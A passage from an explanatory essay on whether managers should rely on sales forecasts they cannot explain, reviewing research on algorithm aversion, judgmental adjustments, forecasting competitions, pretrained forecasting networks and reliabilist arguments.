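Being able to adjust the model made people significantly more willing to use it. The charts had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant, but only 180 of the participants had to choose whether to use the model, and a study of that size can easily miss a modest effect. The results suggest that a company that wants managers to accept a model will gain more by letting them adjust it than by showing them how it works. The control probably has to be easy to use, because Feddersen's participants were least satisfied when they had the most ways to intervene.

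Bohlen and colleagues also warn against treating every change to a forecast as a sign of distrust. Of the 68 participants who predicted more accurately than the model, 67 could see its predictions, and some of them had evidently found and corrected its weaknesses.

The apparent source of a forecast also affects how much people trust it. Önkal and colleagues gave 86 business students the same forecasts of 18 artificial stock price series. Half of the students believed that "state of the art" software had produced the forecasts, and the other half believed that an expert had reviewed and adjusted them. Neither group learned anything about the method. Those who believed an expert was involved made smaller changes to the forecast ranges, so the label changed how much students relied on the forecasts without any difference in their understanding of the method.

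People also lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and lose it faster than they would in a person who gave similar advice, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015. They called this "algorithm aversion", and it occurs even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person. In one of their studies, people who had received no feedback on accuracy preferred a black-box algorithm's advice to a human's, so they didn't object to opacity itself. The British Gas staff who distrusted an accurate model because they remembered its occasional large errors may have had the same aversion, though they also said they didn't understand the model.

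People often reject good advice even when no complicated model is behind it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked members of the public and people at the US military academy at West Point to identify airplanes with an algorithm's help. In rounds where they could confirm the answer by looking, the public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point group 44.4%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

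### Which causal claims hold up

Researchers can choose who gets an explanation, but they can't control whether those people understand it. An explanation also takes up people's time, reveals how much work the method does and shows that somebody made an effort. So if giving people an explanation lowers their reliance on a model, greater understanding may not be the reason.

The results make more sense when the effects on understanding and reliance stand side by side:

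| What people received | Understanding | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of an average (Haubitz and colleagues) | Felt: higher | Lower |
| Explanation of a neural network (Haubitz and colleagues) | Felt: higher | Higher |
| Explanation of an average, for people who knew that demand had no trend (Lehmann and colleagues) | Felt: higher | No clear change |
| The parts of a sales forecast (Feddersen) | Felt: no clear change | Higher |
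| The coefficients of a two-input model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Tested: higher | No clear change |
| The label "adjusted by an expert" (Önkal and colleagues) | No information about the method | Higher |

The first three rows show no consistent link between how well people think they understand a model and how much they rely on it, so it is wrong to say either that understanding a model makes people rely on it or that it puts them off. What they learn about the model seems to matter more. Reliance fell when people learned that the method was simpler than they thought the task required, rose when they learned that it was elaborate, and hardly changed when they already had reason to think a simple method would work.

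The evidence on reported trust looks more favorable to explanation. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and its users' trust in it. A company that explains its model could therefore reasonably expect some gain in trust. But explanation can still have a negative effect in particular cases despite the positive average, as with the Cologne students, and higher trust may not change what people do.

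The evidence that control increases reliance is stronger than the evidence that understanding does, because the experiments on forecasting methods and on bike rentals, conducted more than 20 years apart, both support it. The evidence that understanding helps people catch a model's errors is the weakest. Understanding may help them do so when something directs their attention to the unusual case, or when they have to form their own view before seeing the model's output.

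Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or online workers who used a model once, for less than an hour. Managers see the same model's forecasts every month, remember its failures and know their products. To learn how its own managers would react, a company could explain the model to half of them, chosen at random, and compare how often the two halves changed the forecasts over the next six months and whether the changes helped. It should also ask all the managers, before and after the explanation, what the model would have forecast if the company had sold only 90 boxes, to find out who had understood the model.

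## Should users rely on a forecast they cannot explain?

Managers can reasonably rely on a forecast they can't explain if it has been more accurate than their own and they can tell when its past accuracy is no longer a guide to its future accuracy. They need only a record of forecasts and sales to check the first condition. The second requires some knowledge of the model, though far less than the analyst has.

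### The argument from accuracy

A forecast is no worse because its users find the model hard to understand. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* grants that people discount forecasts from such models, but it concludes that black-box objections "should not influence us against a statistical model", because forecasters want accurate forecasts rather than popular models.

The argument for relying on a forecast that users cannot explain assumes that a good forecast is one that comes close to what happens, and that people can measure how close it came without knowing how it was made. If both assumptions are true, a company should choose between forecasts by their errors, whether the forecasts come from a model, a manager or a consultant with a secret method.

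Forecasters call the usual check *forecast value added*. The company keeps the model's original forecast and the managers' final version, and later compares both with sales. For four products in one month, the result might look like this:

| Product | Model's forecast | Managers' forecast | Sales | Model's error | Managers' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 106 | 115 | 110 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 63 | 48 | 12 | 15 |
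| C | 200 | 210 | 214 | 14 | 4 |
| D | 85 | 99 | 75 | 10 | 24 |
| Average | | | | 10 | 12 |

The managers' changes raised the average error by 20%, from 10 boxes to 12, mostly because of product D. If they had left D alone, their average error would have been 8.5 and they would have beaten the model. Since one product can reverse the result, the company needs many more months of data before it draws a conclusion. It should also compare both with a naive forecast, such as last month's sales repeated. If the naive forecast has an average error of 9, neither the model nor the review meeting is worth its cost.

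Forecasts can also change the sales they predict. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study, describes marketing teams that spend months on a plan to counteract a forecast of low demand. If the plan works, the forecast will look wrong, even if it was right about what would have happened without the plan. The company can allow for this only if someone records what the team did and when.

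### What managers' changes do to accuracy

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. At three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

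*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the food company's forecasters changed 91% of the forecasts from their expensive software. Some changes were so small that the forecasters seemed to be making them to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired and accept the rest.

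Except at the fourth company, a retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the reduction would have been more than 20 points if the forecasters had been allowed only to lower forecasts. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, as when someone raises a forecast of 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. The researchers blame optimism, which forecasters can pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

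Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes do well because they take some nerve, so people make them only when they have reliable information about a coming event. A company shouldn't conclude that its managers ought to make bigger changes, because a manager who doubled every small change would be making larger mistakes.

When the retailer's forecasters raised a forecast, the average percentage error went from 32% to 65%. But they were often trying to make sure that stores would rarely run out, rather than estimating the most likely sales. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 for this reason and still call the new number a forecast. Comparing errors is fair only if the model and the people are predicting the same thing.

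Managers know things that models miss. Feddersen reviews a 1990 study of five companies by Blattberg and Hoch, in which managers' forecasts accounted for an average of 25% of the variation that the models did not explain. Combining the two kinds of forecast improved accuracy. At a British healthcare company, managers were good at spotting the model's inaccurate forecasts, but their corrections were too optimistic.

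Companies can use this knowledge without letting managers overwrite the model. The simplest way is to average the two forecasts. Another, which *Human judgment* attributes to Theil, is to correct the managers' habitual bias. Suppose past sales have followed the line 5 + 0.8 × the managers' forecast. If the managers next forecast 130 boxes, the corrected forecast is 109. According to the chapter, managers who know about the correction may try to outsmart it, for example by forecasting 156 to get 130.

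In a 1983 experiment reported in the journal *Management Science*, *Comparing for Different Time Series Methods the Value of Technical Expertise*, experts and people with limited training forecast 25 time series using three methods, including Box-Jenkins. Technical expertise, analysing each series individually and adjusting forecasts by hand added little accuracy compared with what the paper calls "black box approaches". When people with limited training used the methods, the simpler ones were significantly more accurate than Box-Jenkins.

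So in that experiment, even expertise in the methods added little accuracy. A manager has a different kind of knowledge and may know, for example, that a large customer canceled an order this morning, which an expert can't learn from a chart of past sales.

### Are forecasts that people understand more accurate?

Green and Armstrong think the forecasting methods people can understand are also the more accurate ones, so users don't have to choose between accuracy and comprehension. They found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between complex methods and simple ones, meaning ones that users can understand. In 84% of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. Green and Armstrong advise clients who want accuracy to accept forecasts only from simple, evidence-based procedures.

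Much of Green and Armstrong's evidence comes from the M competitions, which are long-running public forecasting contests. In the first, which covered 1,001 time series, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the 16 more complex ones. By the third, in 2000, the advantage had shrunk to less than 1%. They attribute this to contestants learning from the earlier results and entering fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly.

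The reviewers call their assessments "crude" because the studies define simplicity in different ways, and they don't claim that the review is comprehensive. They also judged for themselves which methods were complex, though they published their ratings so that others could disagree. One team that had studied neural networks disagreed with how the review had analyzed its findings.

Using this review to defend comprehension has a further problem. The review defines simplicity by what users understand, but it compares methods, and a method's accuracy doesn't depend on who understands it. Rewriting ARIMA(0,1,1) as a weighted average doesn't make it more accurate. If complex methods really did worse in these studies, the likelier reason is that they had more parameters to estimate from short, noisy histories and fitted some of the noise.

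Green and Armstrong's better argument for comprehension is that simplicity helps people find mistakes, important omissions and fraud. The experiments on apartment prices give some reason for caution, since seeing a model's coefficients didn't help people notice its errors. But Armstrong and Shapiro did find FAITH's absurd advice to monopolies by reading its formulas.

### Competitions and benchmarks since the review

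The review appeared in 2015, and complex methods have done much better since. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that a hybrid of statistical and machine learning methods won the fourth contest. Its error was nearly 10% lower than the benchmark's, which was an average of standard statistical forecasts. The second-best entry combined eight methods, with weights chosen by a machine learning algorithm. The six entries that used only machine learning did badly, and just one beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports that sophisticated methods had a significant edge in M4, after simple ones had done well in the first three contests.

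The fifth contest is closer to the invented company's situation, because it used daily sales of 3,049 products at ten Walmart stores. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) reports that the winner had 22.4% less error than the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results. Few managers could explain the winning method, which used 220 models, each built from many decision trees, and averaged six of them for each forecast.

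Still, only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat exponential smoothing, and more than half did worse than a naive forecast. The top 50 entries had about 40% less error than exponential smoothing for Walmart's total sales, but only about 3% less for individual products. The managers in the invented company forecast by product, so they might give up very little accuracy by keeping a model they can learn to understand. Some of the gain may have come from better information, since the winning models used prices, promotions and holidays, while exponential smoothing uses only past sales.

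Large pretrained neural networks, whose workings nobody can fully explain, lead the latest forecasting benchmarks. On a smaller version of *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of public forecasting tasks, Amazon's Chronos-2 won about 90% of its comparisons with other models. Automatically chosen ARIMA models won 46% of theirs, and exponential smoothing won 32%. As of September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists Google's TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 at the top of the full benchmark.

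Such results may be misleading if the test data was in a network's training data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate these networks had never appeared in any network's training data. *fev-bench* lists no such overlap for Chronos-2, so memorized answers probably don't explain its lead. Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes and forecasting the next 12 steps of each.

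Neither TimesFM-3 nor the older methods were better overall. TimesFM-3 was rarely the best, but its average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given type and length of series. Every older method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best method for at least one type and length. Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing did worst on seasonal data covering only two yearly cycles, too little for the software to fit a seasonal model. With at least four cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process.

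The same study also tested the models on real data from after TimesFM-3's documented training period, using 101 American economic series for January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had about 11% less error on average than TimesFM-3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. TimesFM-3's average error was raised by a few series in which it continued a recent movement, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024, much too far.

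Green and Armstrong's finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule. A company that refuses every forecast its managers can't understand will sometimes get less accurate forecasts, most clearly when it forecasts totals or has only a short history for each product. For a single product with several years of monthly sales, a small model may do as well or better. The company can compare the two on its own data. It would have to negotiate a license before using TimesFM-3 in its business, because Google has released the model's parameters for non-commercial use only.

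### What past accuracy leaves out

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by clinicians and by formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly every study. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies had favored the clinicians. But Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. If an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would disregard the equation.

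Even an equation with an excellent record can't account for the broken leg, because its inputs don't include that fact. A sales model has the same limitation when a customer goes bankrupt or a truckload of stock burns. A person has to notice the fact and know that the model doesn't include it. It is obvious that the equation leaves out a broken leg, but users may not know whether their sales model includes a promotion, because some models do and others don't.

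People who are free to overrule a formula can start to see broken legs where there are none. Fildes and Goodwin heard forecasters say that sales had jumped because customers stocked up before a price increase, and that high interest rates had kept this from happening the year before. People can find a story like this for almost any random movement. A broken leg, by contrast, is a specific, well-established fact whose effect is large and hard to dispute.

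*Human judgment* describes human-guided learning, a way to limit the damage. The manager only reports that a special event will take place, and an algorithm estimates its effect from earlier events. The method has worked surprisingly well in a large retail setting. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent built on a language model revises the initial forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. If managers can see that evidence, they can check the reason for a revision even when they can't explain the initial forecast.

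A forecasting record also comes from conditions that may not last. Suppose a competitor opens nearby and sales of a product fall from 106 boxes a month to 56 and stay there. In its simplest version, the sales model corrects 30% of each error, so its forecasts will be too high by 50 boxes in the first month, then 35, 24.5, 17 and 12. A manager who knows about the 30% correction can predict this as soon as the competitor opens and lower the forecasts by hand until the model catches up. If she knew only that the average error is 10 boxes, she would discover the problem after the forecasts had already been wrong.

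Changes in the data are harder to handle when nobody can explain the model. Doboszewski and Elder describe a machine learning model that estimated the density of matter in simulated universes, to within 10%, from the properties of a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Because the model was opaque, its makers couldn't easily tell which of the patterns it had learned didn't hold in the other simulations.

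Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. A good record is a respectable defense, and probably a better one than intuition. A manager could tell the finance director that the model's average error has been 10 boxes while the managers' has been 12. But how much to produce also depends on what an unsold box costs compared with a disappointed customer, and on how far sales might differ from the forecast. Many of the people interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* said that managers often don't grasp the difference between a single number and a range of outcomes, and get confused or angry when a forecast "turns out wrong".

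*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a medical review, notes that the law hasn't fully settled who is responsible when a diagnosis made with AI support harms a patient. Ebrahim and colleagues suggest that when a company has to justify its forecasts to a regulator, ARIMA's advantages may outweigh a difference in accuracy, because an auditor can examine its parameters and the theory behind its ranges. They write that when TimesFM-3 forecasts badly, "there is nothing to inspect".

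### Reliability without insight

Some philosophers hold that people can be justified in believing a system's results without any insight into how it works. Doboszewski and Elder quote a 2021 statement of this view by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who call it *computational reliabilism*. On their view, researchers may believe an AI system's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

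The view requires more than a good score. *From understanding to justifying* applies it to forensic evidence and bases reliability on several kinds of "reliability indicators", including the methods, standards and practices people follow when they design, use and maintain an algorithm. The view also allows occasional errors, as any realistic standard must. But an average can hide the errors that matter most, such as the rare, expensive ones that made British Gas staff doubt an accurate model.

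The debate is most active in medicine. As *Putting explainable AI in context* recounts, London argues that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, so careful testing matters more than explanation, and patients suffer when people put explanation first. Grote and Berens reply that machine learning finds only correlations, and that doctors who use uninterpretable systems could lose their patients' trust. Rudin argues that, in principle, people can replace any inexplicable system with an interpretable one. London answers that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

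The Walmart results partly support Rudin. For individual products, exponential smoothing came within about 3% of the best entries, so using it instead would have reduced accuracy only slightly. For total sales the gap was about 40%, though someone could surely have built a better interpretable model for that purpose.

Doboszewski and Elder take a middle position. They consider astronomers who photograph black holes, who have more data than they can process and could work faster with machine learning. They argue that these astronomers can trust an opaque method without explaining it if they train it on sufficiently varied data, keep track of the biases their choices introduce, and test it where they already have results from other methods. If they want to use it on something new, such as finer detail than a telescope can resolve, its results must also agree with those of independent methods.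 The algorithm PRIMO has produced an image of the black hole M87* that is twice as sharp as the original, but Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail because nothing independent confirms it.

These conditions suit sales forecasting well. The sales history should include bad years as well as good ones, and someone should check whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Each month's sales provide a new test in familiar circumstances. When circumstances are unfamiliar, as with a new product or a halved price, the company could compare the network's forecast with a simple model's and a manager's. Forecasts of 106, 109 and 112 would be mildly reassuring, provided the manager hadn't seen the other two first. If the manager's forecast were 190 instead, someone should ask the manager to explain the difference.

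Someone has to understand these tests, but not every user has to. Managers can rely on the analyst's account of them, much as a patient relies on a doctor's account of a drug trial.

### What a manager needs to know

To use the sales model well, a manager needs answers to a handful of questions. The analyst could give most of the same answers about a pretrained neural network:

| Question | The sales model, in its simplest version | A pretrained neural network |
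|---|---|---|
| What information does it use? | The product's past monthly sales, and nothing about promotions or competitors | The same sales history, plus any other inputs the analyst adds |
| How strongly does it react to a surprise? | It adds 30% of the surprise to the next forecast | The analyst can change the latest month's sales and run it again, but the answer may differ between products |
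| How far off is it usually? | 10 boxes on average, compared with 12 after the managers' changes | The analyst can measure this on months that came after the network's training |
| What does the number mean? | Average expected sales | Often the middle of the range of possible outcomes |

The last question matters most for products that sell rarely. Suppose a spare part sells in three months out of ten, five at a time. Its average sales are 1.5 a month, but its median is zero because most months have no sales. TimesFM-3 forecasts the median, so a manager who used its forecast to decide how many to stock would keep none. Ebrahim and colleagues found that on data of this kind, its forecasts were no better than always predicting zero.

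With these answers, a manager can adopt the rule of changing the forecast only when the model's inputs lack a specific fact that is likely to have a large effect, and of recording that fact with the change. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of companies in a survey claimed to record their reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. After a year, managers can use such a record to learn which of their reasons were good.

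The manager can do all of this without knowing what θ stands for, why the software chose 0.3 over 0.25, or how it searched for the answer, but the analyst needs to know these things. If the average error rises from 10 boxes to 18 over the spring, the manager can see that something has gone wrong but will need the analyst to find out what.
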